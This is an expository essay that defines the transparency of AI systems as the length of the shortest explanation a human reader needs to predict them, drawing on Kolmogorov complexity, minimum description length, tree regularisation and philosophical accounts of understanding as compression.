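# Defining transparency as the length of the explanation a human needs to predict a system

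## The definition and where it comes from

One proposal is that a system is more transparent the shorter the explanation a person needs to predict what it will do. The system can be any machine or piece of software, but the people who developed the idea mostly had machine learning in mind, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs often perform well even though nobody, including their builders, can say why they give the answers they do. Researchers say such programs lack "transparency" or "interpretability", but they have used both words loosely. Defining transparency by the length of an explanation replaces this loose usage with a quantity.

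### The formula

Write S for the system. Its score is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(S)=\min\{\,|e| \;:\; e\in L,\ \mathrm{err}_Q(R,e,t)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here e is an explanation, meaning any message about the system that the reader gets before making predictions, and |e| is its length. L is the language the explanation has to be in. R is the reader, a person with a stated background and stated tools, and t is the reader's time limit. The question set Q consists of the inputs on which the reader must predict the system, together with how often each one occurs. The error err is the share of those predictions that the reader gets wrong (or the size of the miss, where the outputs are numbers), and the tolerance ε is the largest error that counts as success. The definition measures transparency by the length of the shortest explanation in L that brings the reader's error on Q to ε or less, so a small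 number means a transparent system. If no explanation does this, the minimum does not exist, and the system is opaque to that reader.

Nobody seems to have published the definition in exactly this form. It combines several proposals that each include either a human reader or a measure of length, but not both. The definition is also less complete than it appears, because "this system is transparent" is neither true nor false until someone specifies L, R, t, Q and ε.

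One can also fix the length and ask how accurate the reader gets:

$$a_k(S)=\max\{\,1-\mathrm{err}_Q(R,e,t) \;:\; e\in L,\ |e|\le k\,\}$$

This reverse form suits experiments better, because giving everyone the same one-page explanation and counting their right answers is easier than finding the shortest explanation that works. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right, so an explanation should be judged by how much better readers score with it than similar readers score without it.

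The two forms carry the same information if one knows the whole curve of length against error. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this for explanations that are computer programs: the best error at length k is at most δ exactly when k is at least the length that δ requires. The proof needs little more than the fact that raising the length limit never rules out an explanation, so it also applies to human readers. A single point on each curve is not enough to compare two systems, because the curves can cross, and then which system is "more transparent" depends on the length or error level chosen.

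### Three small systems

Three toy systems make the blanks easier to see. Each takes eight binary inputs and gives one binary output. The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, so a table with 256 rows fully describes any such system.

- The parity system outputs 1 when the number of ones among its inputs is odd, and 0 when it is even.
- The patched system does the same, except on four of the 256 inputs, where it gives the opposite answer.
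- The random table has no rule behind it. Somebody tossed a fair coin for each of the 256 inputs and wrote down the results, and the system looks them up.

Suppose the reader is an adult who can count and has a minute per question, the explanation is in English, and the questions cover all 256 inputs equally often. One sentence is then enough to predict the parity system without error. The same sentence gives the wrong answer for 4 of the patched system's 256 inputs, about 1.6 per cent, so the two systems are equally transparent at a tolerance of 2 per cent. At zero tolerance, the patched system's explanation must also list the four exceptions, which adds 32 digits. The random table at zero tolerance needs an explanation about as long as the list of all 256 answers, unless the coin tosses happened to form a simple pattern. At a tolerance of 50 per cent, "always give the more common answer"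 is enough for any of the three systems.

The question set matters just as much. If the four exceptional inputs are the ones a user cares about, and they make up half of the questions, the parity sentence fails half the time on the patched system. If the reader has a second instead of a minute, the sentence may fail on the parity system too, because the reader has not finished counting.

The choice of language can even reverse the ranking. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an output. A tree for the parity system has to check all eight inputs on every path, because flipping any single input always changes the output. A tree for the random table can sometimes stop early, when the remaining rows all have the same output, and needs about 7.4 questions on average. So if explanations must be decision trees, the random table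 is slightly more transparent than the parity system, even though a child could apply the parity rule.

### Neural networks and their parameters

Most of the argument about transparency concerns neural networks. A neural network is made of many copies of a simple part called a unit. In the oldest version, a unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. Networks with the same layout differ only in their weights and thresholds, which are called parameters.

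A network for the parity system can have eight units in a middle layer and one at the end. Each middle unit adds up the eight inputs, and unit k outputs 1 if the total is at least k and 0 otherwise. The last unit adds the outputs of units 1, 3, 5 and 7 and subtracts those of units 2, 4, 6 and 8. If three of the inputs are ones, units 1, 2 and 3 output 1, and the last unit computes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct because three is odd. The network has 81 parameters: 64 weights and 8 thresholds in the middle layer, and 8 weights and one threshold in the last unit.

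In practice nobody chooses the parameters by hand. Training starts from random numbers, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that people specify how the network learns and not what it learns. A trained parity network could give the same 256 answers with 81 numbers that show none of the pattern above. Someone who has those numbers has, in a sense, all the information about the network. The one-sentence explanation still exists, but finding it takes work. The parameters of today's large models fill terabytes, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone could reduce such a file to a paragraph.

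### Other things that go by the name

In policy and business, transparency usually means disclosure. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven meanings of the word, most of which involve disclosing something, such as how a company collected its data or what another laboratory would need to reproduce a result. Disclosing a system is different from having a short explanation of it. A company can publish every parameter of a network without making the public any better at predicting it, and a secret system can have a one-sentence explanation that only its owner knows. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler treat access, openness and documentation as separate axes, though they add that nobody can interpret a model they can't access, however simple it is.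 In terms of the formula, access affects who can find a good explanation but not how short the best one is.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also sets concealment aside and divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel's examples show why a scientist might have any one of these without the others. Climate models accumulate local fixes that aren't motivated by theory, so even competent programmers lose track of the algorithm as a whole. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code won't reveal that this has happened.

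Creel's kinds of transparency describe what a person knows about a system, while the formula measures how much a person must be told to predict it. The random table arguably has all of Creel's kinds once it is open for inspection, because its algorithm is "look up the row", its code is one line long, and a run does nothing unexpected. But by the formula, at low tolerance, it is about as opaque as a system of that size can be.

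### From simulatability to description length

The human reader in this definition comes from Zachary Lipton's article *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which first circulated in 2016. Lipton complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he set out several possible meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person given the input and the parameters can "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Decomposability is looser and requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether there is a proof that it always reaches the same solution.

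Lipton noticed that simulatability might mean two things, a small model or a short calculation. A balanced decision tree with 4,096 end points is large, but it reaches any answer after twelve questions. What counts as a "reasonable" time is also subjective, though human limits keep it within a few orders of magnitude. So no type of model is inherently transparent. A deep tree, or a linear formula with thousands of terms, can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

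Creel objects that being able to step through one calculation proves little. The only path a person can trace might be the failure case that immediately produces an error message, and the transparency of the whole system would then depend on how simple its simplest path happens to be. Lipton may have meant every path, but the wording could also mean just one. In the formula, this ambiguity becomes a choice of question set, and a set containing only one easy question is a poor choice.

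In June 2018, Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed building tools that turn a trained neural network into pseudocode, the half-formal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). He wanted the pseudocode to cover the network's whole mechanism, and developers would read it without running the system. It could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided each step had pseudocode of its own, and so on down to pieces that a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour. Putting all the pieces back together must give the original network, or one so close that the difference does not matter. The steps must also be meaningful, which rules out accurate but useless descriptions such as "apply the first 128 layers, then the other 128".

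Filan also linked this to compression. Engineers can often shrink a network with little loss by deleting connections or rounding off parameters, which suggested to Filan that the fine detail contains little of what a reader would need to know. Compression and understanding also seemed to him to be related in theory, through the mathematics of description length.

The proposal limits each smallest piece to an hour of pen and paper but doesn't limit the number of pieces, so the reader is a team rather than one person. Filan confirmed in a later post, *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, that the system has to be transparent to its developers, not to the public, and that no single developer needs to understand all of it. A commenter on that post contrasted mechanistic transparency with ordinary interpretability, which typically concerns why a program did something on one particular input.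 The commenter classed a small decision tree as mechanistically transparent and a large one as only interpretable.

Matthew Barnett's post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* starts from a different complaint about simulatability. If a person must be able to work through a program's decisions in reasonable time, then a program that outperforms people seems unable to qualify, because a person could match it just by simulating it. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that samples a great many continuations of the game and picks the move that does best. The method is easy to learn and hopelessly slow by hand. (A commenter replied that training might one day hit on a radically simple rule that people had missed, which would be both superhuman and easy to simulate.)

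Barnett therefore separates two abilities. Decision simulatability is the ability to step through the procedure and reach the same output for any input. Theory simulatability is the ability to operate the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, after a few hours of study and with no further access to the source. Time and paper are unlimited once the study period ends. Because the sheet starts blank, the reader can't copy out the parameters and has to work from memory, so the test implicitly limits the length of what the reader can bring to it.

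One commenter suggested that the distinction was really about compressibility, but added that an algorithm may have a very short description that nobody can find in the time available. The same commenter proposed Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length, as a better match. Another pointed out that anyone who knows the training procedure and has the data could rebuild a neural network on paper. Barnett answered that this makes the training transparent but leaves the trained model as obscure as before.

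Barnett hoped that training could favour transparent networks, and took the method in *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) as a first attempt. Training normally penalises wrong answers. Regularisation adds a second penalty for some other unwanted property, most often large parameters. Wu and colleagues penalised networks that a small decision tree cannot imitate. Their procedure records the network's yes-or-no outputs on a reference set of examples, fits a decision tree to those outputs, and counts the questions on each example's path through the tree. The penalty is the average of these counts, called the average path length. Training requires knowing how the penalty changes when a parameter moves slightly, and fitting a tree does not provide this, so they used a second, small network that learns to estimate the path length from the first network's parameters.

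On an artificial task, networks trained this way scored about 0.9 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1), and the trees imitating them used about ten questions on average. Networks with the usual penalties reached that score only with trees that used more than 25. Across this task, two kinds of medical data and speech recordings, the trees' predictions matched their networks' on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases. A specialist in sepsis found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible, since it included questions about breathing, but found the one for deaths in hospital odd, because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying. Training takes less than 4 per cent longer on average, because Wu and colleagues retrain the second network only once in 25 passes through the data. A pass takes 3,977 seconds with retraining and 2,116 without, which averages 2,191.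 Barnett calls the extra training time a crucial flaw because it nearly doubles, but that is true only of the passes with retraining.

Tree regularisation specifies most of the terms in the formula. The language is decision trees, the questions are the test cases, and the error is the 7 to 19 per cent of cases on which the tree and the network disagree. However, path length measures the work of using an explanation, not its length, and a tree with short paths can still be enormous. Wu and colleagues chose path length because counting every node might penalise an accurate tree for the complex logic it needs on a few outliers. The disagreements between the tree and the network are a more serious weakness. A commenter asked Barnett what to do if something goes wrong in exactly those cases, and Barnett had no good answer ready.

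Sometimes no small decision tree imitates the network well enough. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalises path length separately in each region. The reader then gets several short explanations, each with its own set of questions.

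*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition. It starts from an informal one that several authors had used, on which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The formal version requires that running the function and translating its output into human terms gives the same answer as translating the input into human terms and letting the person infer the answer. Interpretability in this sense depends on the user, and it comes in degrees because the two answers may match on some inputs and not on others. A complete check means trying every input, which is feasible for 256 inputs but would take about 10³⁰ trials for a hundred black-or-white pixels.

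The idea of measuring length comes from a second group of papers. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to a model's description length, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it, but insist that the user decides what counts as interpretable. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) look for the least complex explanation that is faithful to the model up to a threshold the user sets. They concede that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability, but use a substitute that a computer can calculate from the model's structure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists brevity among the most popular substitutes for interpretability and adds that only tests with people can measure interpretability itself.

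Rao comes closest to the formula itself, with a function that gives the least complexity an explanation needs to keep the error within a given bound. But Rao's explanations are programs, and in place of a human reader there is, in effect, a computer that can run any program for as long as it takes. For that computer an adequate explanation always exists, because the model can serve as its own explanation. A human who spends an hour with the model's parameters may be no better able to predict what the model will do.

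## How the length of an explanation is counted

The formula for transparency does not specify how to measure |e|, the length of an explanation. Pages and words are poor units because a change of typeface or a translation alters the count. Information theory uses the bit, a choice between two alternatives such as 0 and 1. A message of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so it can identify one of 2ⁿ things. For text, the number of bits per character depends on the size of the alphabet. A character from a set of 32 takes 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32, and one of the 128 characters in ASCII, the basic character set of computing, takes 7.

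The random table is easy to measure, because writing out its 256 answers in order takes 256 bits. The parity rule is harder to measure, because the same rule can be written at different lengths. "Output 1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0." has 51 characters, which at 7 bits each makes 357 bits, or 101 more than a table of its answers. "Is the count of ones odd?" takes 175 bits. In the programming language Python, `lambda x:sum(x)%2` takes 119 bits, and in the terse language APL, `≠/` takes 16, at 8 bits per symbol.

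### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity removes some of this arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can produce any number of them.

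The restriction to programs avoids a paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words" itself describes that number in twelve words. A program avoids this problem because it either prints the number or does not. Similarly, the definition of transparency can allow explanations in English because the test of a message is the reader's answers, not what the message refers to.

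Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a long random number and x is three times y, then K(x) is large but K(x|y) is tiny, since the program only has to multiply by three. For explanations, y is whatever the reader already has. A reader who knows the word "parity" needs only that word, which is 42 bits. A reader who already has a copy of the random table needs no explanation of it.

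A counting argument proves that most tables have no short description. There are 2²⁴⁷ − 1 messages of 246 bits or fewer (one empty message, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on), and 2²⁵⁶ possible tables with 256 rows. Each message describes at most one table, so the share of tables that can be shortened by 10 bits or more is below 2²⁴⁷/2²⁵⁶, which is 1 in 512. Rao uses the same count to put an upper limit on how many systems can have a simple explanation. The argument holds for any reader, human or computer, who always interprets the same message the same way and can't look the system up.

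### Rules with exceptions

The patched system has a natural description in two parts, the parity rule and then the four exceptions. This is the form that descriptions take under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as a way of choosing between hypotheses. In the version that Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls crude, the best hypothesis M for some data D is the one that minimises

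$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits well, only its errors are left to describe. Scientists use the principle to avoid overfitting. A complicated enough curve passes through every point on a graph, but describing that curve takes more bits than it saves in describing the points.

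For the patched system, D is the list of 256 outputs and M is the parity rule. Listing the exceptions one after another takes 32 bits, which is slightly wasteful, because the order of the list carries no information. The number of ways to choose 4 inputs from 256 is 174,792,640, and a number that says which choice is the right one takes

$$\log_2\binom{256}{4}\approx 27.4 \text{ bits}$$

The description must also give the number of exceptions, which takes about 8 bits, or fewer in a code that uses shorter strings for smaller numbers. When the rule is written in Python, the total is about 154 bits, compared with 256 for the table.

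The saving shrinks as exceptions accumulate. If the rule failed on 26 inputs, about a tenth of all inputs, the list of exceptions would take 118 bits and the total would be 245, so the rule would hardly be worth stating. With 128 exceptions, the list alone would take 252 bits.

The same sum works for hypotheses that give probabilities instead of firm answers. A code has a limited supply of short codewords, and a codeword of n bits uses up a share of 2⁻ⁿ, so a one-bit codeword uses up half the supply. The code with the shortest average length gives each outcome a share equal to its probability. An outcome with probability p therefore gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, which is called its surprisal. A certain outcome needs zero bits, an outcome with an even chance needs one, and an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance needs about ten.

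Suppose someone states the parity rule for the patched system and adds that it fails one time in 64. Every output that follows the rule then has probability 63/64 and takes 0.023 bits, and every exception has probability 1/64 and takes 6 bits. (A code can average a fraction of a bit per output by encoding many outputs together.) The 252 regular outputs and 4 exceptions add up to 29.7 bits, slightly more than 27.4 because this code allows for other numbers of exceptions. Without any rule, each output has probability 1/2 and takes 1 bit, for a total of 256. Overstating the rule's reliability also lengthens the description. If the person says it fails one time in 10,000, each exception takes 13.3 bits and the total rises to 53. Better predictions therefore make the description shorter, provided the stated confidence is about right.

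### Leaving the exceptions out

The parity rule alone predicts the patched system with 98.4 per cent accuracy, so a reader who can tolerate four errors can leave out the list of exceptions and all the bits it would take. Rate-distortion theory is the study of this trade-off between length and error. It is also the mathematics behind photo compression, which discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss.

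For any system of this size, an explanation that leaves at most four errors can be made exact by adding a list of them, which takes 27.4 bits plus the bits needed to state how many there are. Tolerating four errors therefore can't shorten the explanation by more than that, at least for a reader who can use such a list. For the random table, an explanation with 98.4 per cent accuracy still needs about 229 bits, and one that gets a tenth of the answers wrong needs about 138.

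MDL normally minimises the sum of the two parts, so one bit of rule counts the same as one bit of corrections. Gauderis and colleagues apply the principle to explanations of neural networks but keep the two parts separate. They fix the error threshold in advance, like the tolerance ε, instead of adding the error to the length. They can do this because a network's outputs are available exactly, whereas someone who fits a curve to measurements doesn't know how much of the scatter is noise.

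Grünwald and Vitányi take a different view of what a description can leave out. They discuss sending a picture of rain through a channel with little capacity. The sender can say that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The result has the right general properties, although the drops are in different places. In the same way, "256 tosses of a fair coin" fully describes the structure of the random table, and Grünwald and Vitányi would count only that structure as meaningful information. By that standard the table is very simple. But a reader with this description still gets half of the answers wrong. Transparency is defined by getting the answers right, so the length of the explanation has to include every entry in the table.

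### How much the choice of language matters

The four versions of the parity rule ranged from 16 to 357 bits, and the invariance theorem limits how large such differences can be. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant C such that, for every object, the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most C bits. This is because anyone can run a Java program in LISP by putting a translator, written in LISP, in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so the shortest LISP program is at most that much longer than the shortest Java program. The same argument works in the other direction.

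The constant hardly matters for large objects. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a 1965 remark by Kolmogorov that complexities measured in different reasonable languages should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes a definite number. The novel has about three million characters, and a few hundred bits is less than one of its longer sentences. But a few hundred bits is more than the whole 256-row table. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it supports meaningful statements about how complexity grows as objects get longer, not about the exact complexity of any one object.

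The uncertainty doubles when comparing two systems. Changing the language might lengthen one explanation by C bits and shorten the other by C, so the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the gap is more than 2C. If C is 300, the gap has to exceed 600 bits, or about 86 characters of English. A one-sentence difference between two paragraph-long explanations therefore doesn't establish which system is more transparent unless everyone has agreed on the language beforehand.

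The theorem does not cover restricted languages such as decision trees. A decision tree for the parity of n inputs needs 2ⁿ end points, while the Python program has 17 characters for any number of inputs, so the difference in length grows without limit.

One remedy is to count the decoding instructions as part of the length. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) treats compression as fair only if the compressed string comes with its instructions for decompression, and counts both. Otherwise anyone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the system they want to explain. For human readers, a glossary therefore counts as part of the explanation unless the reader already knows the terms, but somebody still has to decide what the reader knows. Grünwald reports that some users of MDL simply picked codes for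 their hypotheses that seemed reasonable. He objects that this risks making the results arbitrary, because the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another. For neural networks, the code must also specify how precisely to write each parameter, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice changes the balance between the two parts.

### Why nobody can be sure of the shortest length

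Even with the language fixed, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. The proof uses the same idea as the paradox of the twenty words. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each one, and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. Suppose the code for this takes 1,000 bits. Writing down the number one million takes about 40 more, so the second program is about 1,040 bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the code takes more than 1,000 bits, a large enough target gives the same contradiction.

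A computer can approach the answer from above. It runs all programs in parallel and keeps track of the length of the shortest one that has printed the object so far. This length eventually reaches the true minimum, but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and might print the object later. By an argument like the one above, every sound set of axioms also has a limit, some number of bits above which it can't be used to prove the complexity of any particular string lies. Counting shows that nearly all long strings are incompressible, but nobody can prove that a particular string is incompressible if it is long enough.

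So any explanation in hand gives only an upper limit. If somebody produces a 150-bit explanation that works, the system is at least that transparent. If nobody has found one, the system may be opaque or people may not have looked in the right place. Suppose that the random table had come from the binary digits of π, starting at the ten-thousandth, instead of from a coin. It would pass for random with almost anyone until somebody mentioned π. (A reader with a minute per question could do little with the hint, but that is a separate problem.)

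Showing that system A is more transparent than system B requires a short explanation of A and a reason to believe that B has no short explanation. In practice, people compare the best explanations they know of, so the result partly reflects how hard someone has looked for an explanation of each system.

The proof concerns programs that may run forever, but the definition of transparency gives the reader a time limit. Every trial therefore ends, so in principle one could find the shortest explanation by trying every message on the reader, in order of length, until one works. In practice there are too many messages to try, about 10³⁰ of 100 bits, and finding small descriptions is hard even for quite restricted kinds of system.

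Practical versions of MDL avoid the problem by using weaker languages, such as polynomials, in which a computer can find the shortest description. Grünwald notes that these versions miss some regularities. File compressors have the same limitation. For example, gzip shortens files using repeated stretches and uneven frequencies, so it would not shorten the digits of π.

### Absolute or relative length

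If transparency is about what a reader needs in order to predict a system, an explanation's length should be counted in bits and not relative to the size of the system, even if that seems unfair to large systems. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses a relative test for models of data, in which a model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is smaller than L(D), the length of the raw data. By this test, the 51-character parity sentence fails for eight inputs, because it takes 357 bits and the table takes 256. It passes for nine inputs, where the table takes 512 bits. For twenty inputs the table takes 1,048,576 bits, and the sentence is 0.03 per cent of its length. A ratio would therefore make the twenty-input system about 4,000 times as transparent as the eight-input one, although the reader uses the same sentence for both and has only a little more counting to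 do.

The ratio also depends on what counts as the raw system. At 32 bits each, a common precision, the 81 parameters of the hand-built parity network take 2,592 bits, ten times as many as the table. A developer could halve the ratio by doubling the network's size with units that do nothing. Using the shortest program as the standard would prevent this, but it would make the ratio useless for exact explanations. Rao proves that an exact explanation in the form of a program needs K(f) bits, where f is the function the system computes, so the ratio would be 1 for every system. Absolute length is therefore a better measure of transparency, though a ratio is a good measure of how much an explanation saves compared with a particular raw description.

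When transparency is measured by absolute length, a system that always outputs 0 is about as transparent as anything can be, and so is a machine that has broken down in a predictable way. This is correct, because anyone can predict such a system, but it makes transparency a bad goal on its own, since a developer could reach it by building something useless. Some tasks allow a system to be both transparent and good. One example, from *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026), is the task of returning the input unchanged, where the best possible system has a trivial explanation.

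When the right behaviour is itself complicated, something has to give. Rao's result already implies this for exact explanations, because an exact explanation is a complete description of the behaviour and can't be shorter than the shortest one. Suzuki and Wang bring in performance as well. Let x be a question, y the right answer, Q(y|x) the probability that the system gives this answer, and e an explanation from which a computer can recover all the system's probabilities. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that on average

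$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+|e|\;\ge\; C(y\mid x)$$

where C is a version of conditional Kolmogorov complexity. The left side is a two-part code. Anyone with the explanation can work out the system's probabilities and then needs only the surprisal of y to write down the answer, so together the two parts describe y and cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If the right answers are complex and the system gives them high probability, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI systems will always be incomplete.

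The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It covers only exact explanations, and the paper leaves tolerance for error to future work. It also never requires an explanation much longer than one answer, because C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y. For a chatbot that writes one page at a time, it can't rule out an exact explanation of about a page. For a system that only answers yes or no, it requires almost no length, even though an exact explanation of the random table takes 256 bits.

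## Whether understanding is a kind of compression

Counting bits shows how long an explanation is, but it doesn't show why anyone should prefer a short explanation to a long one that works equally well. Part of the answer is that reading takes time. A more ambitious answer is that a shorter explanation gives better understanding. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a thing is to hold something compact in mind from which one can derive a great deal about it.
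2. Compactness is a matter of length.
3. So if two explanations let a reader derive the same things, the shorter one gives the better understanding.

The argument's premises are about what a person has in mind, but its conclusion is about a message that somebody sends. A reader who hears the word "parity" receives 42 bits but draws on a concept that took some schooling to learn. The argument must therefore also assume that a short message leaves the reader with something compact. This assumption is fairly safe when all the readers have the same background. The first premise is more contentious, and philosophers of science were arguing over versions of it before any of them measured understanding in bits.

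### Counting assumptions and patterns

Water turns to steam because heat makes its molecules move fast enough to overcome the forces between them. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asked how such an explanation helps people understand boiling. He rejected three answers. The first is that it gives people grounds to expect steam, but a falling barometer gives grounds to expect a storm without explaining it. The second is that explanations reduce the unfamiliar to the familiar. Physicists often do the opposite, explaining the reflection of light, which everybody has seen, by electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger. Most people are also familiar with refrigerators without understanding them. The third is that scientists in each period have their own taste in what counts as intelligible. Friedman hoped for a more objective answer. He argued that understanding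 is psychological, but so is rational belief, and what it is rational to believe on given evidence doesn't vary from person to person. If he is right, a definition of transparency can include a reader without becoming a matter of individual taste, because one reader can stand for a large class of people.

His own answer, as Salmon (1990) summarises it, is that understanding grows as the number of independently acceptable assumptions falls. Without the word "independently", joining ten laws with "and" would count as reducing them to one, even though accepting the result still requires ten separate bodies of evidence.

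Kitcher had objected that good explanations often draw on several independent laws at once, and that Friedman's way of counting gives them no credit. *Explanation = Unification?* replies that a modified version of Friedman's theory meets this objection, but finds serious problems with the idea of independent acceptability. In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) counted argument patterns instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it. One pattern in evolutionary biology is that the common ancestors of two groups had a certain trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing happened to change it, so both groups have it. Biologists can fill in the blanks with hundreds of groups and traits. Understanding improves when fewer patterns yield more conclusions. But the pattern "α, therefore α" yields every truth, so the theory also has to require that patterns be hard to fill in.

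According to Queloz and Beckmann's summary, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert argue in *Outline of a Theory of Scientific Understanding* (1994) that people gain understanding when they can explain the same phenomena from fewer separate assumptions.

Measuring length in bits deals with both cheats. Joining ten laws with "and" doesn't make them any shorter. The pattern "α, therefore α" is short, but using it means writing out every fact in full in place of α, and a two-part description counts those bits too. But length, like patterns, fails to capture the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, though the two calculations are equally short. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, lists this among the problems that a theory of explanation must solve, and *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of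 Asymmetry* argues that unifying power can't solve it.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* applies description length to what a person has in mind. Under his definition, UC*, one person understands an object o better than another does in a context C to the extent that the first can generate more information about o, of a kind useful in C, from an accurate representation with a smaller description length. The person must have both the representation and a process for unpacking it, and the information must include some sense of which information is relevant in C. Description length is the two-part sum from MDL, the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of whatever it leaves over.

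Most of these clauses are there to handle particular cases. A philosophy lecturer may understand logic well enough to grade a class, but perhaps not well enough to win a job over Alfred Tarski, so the definition makes understanding relative to a context. Someone who can recite the fonts in a logic textbook has plenty of information about logic, but none that a logician could use, so the definition requires useful information. Without the clause about relevance, a person who produced many facts but couldn't pick out the ones that mattered would count as understanding more. Wilkenfeld is less committed to the accuracy requirement, and says that anyone who thinks false theories can give understanding may drop it.

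His main example is a proof of soundness, which shows that the rules of a logical system never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A fellow graduate student once memorised such a proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A logician instead remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy and works out the rest, so she would word the proof differently each time. She would also be stuck if she forgot the rules, but she can reconstruct much more of the proof from each thing she remembers.

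This example supports the idea that understanding is compression less clearly than it seems to. The student struggles when he forgets a step, and recovering from that depends on redundancy. The shortest possible description of a proof has no redundancy, so losing one bit could ruin everything after it. Someone who had stored the proof in that form would be worse off after a lapse than the student. The logician copes because she can reach most of the steps in more than one way, which depends on how her knowledge is connected and only partly on how compact it is.

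One objection Wilkenfeld considers is that some compressions seem to bring no understanding. For example, someone could store a short rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorize the rest. He answers that UC* is about people, so it counts only what would let a person reconstruct the information, and hardly anyone could store a proof that way. When people do use such methods, he thinks they often gain some understanding. For instance, someone who knows that the next splotch in Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* is probably blue knows something about the painting.

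Another objection concerns his six-year-old daughter, who understands that he came home late because a meeting ran long. She has a single fact and nothing to unpack. He grants that she has some understanding. UC* implies only that his spouse, who has sat through such meetings and can say why they overrun, has more. That seems right, but the spouse's advantage appears only when there are further questions. If the question set contains only "Why was he late?", the child does as well as the adult.

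Wilkenfeld concedes more about curves. Suppose 22 measurements follow a quadratic curve, apart from some random error. A curve with powers up to ten will fit them more closely but predict new measurements less well, because it has fitted the error too. Wilkenfeld concedes that for someone who cares only about these 22 points, the complicated curve gives more understanding than the quadratic with a list of its errors. He may not need to concede this. The complicated curve has only 11 adjustable numbers, so in general it can't pass through all 22 points either, and a fair comparison must include a list of its errors as well. By a standard approximation, describing each adjustable number takes ½ log₂ 22 bits, or about 2.2. The eight extra numbers therefore add about 18 bits, while the closer fit shortens the list of errors by about 9 bits on average. The quadratic with its errors is therefore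 usually the shorter description, even of the original 22 points.

A person who remembers facts in full can also have the short version. So if understanding is compression, someone with a superb memory can still understand things, even if they might seem to have no need to. Wilkenfeld, for example, knows the multiplication table by heart and can also work it out by repeated addition.

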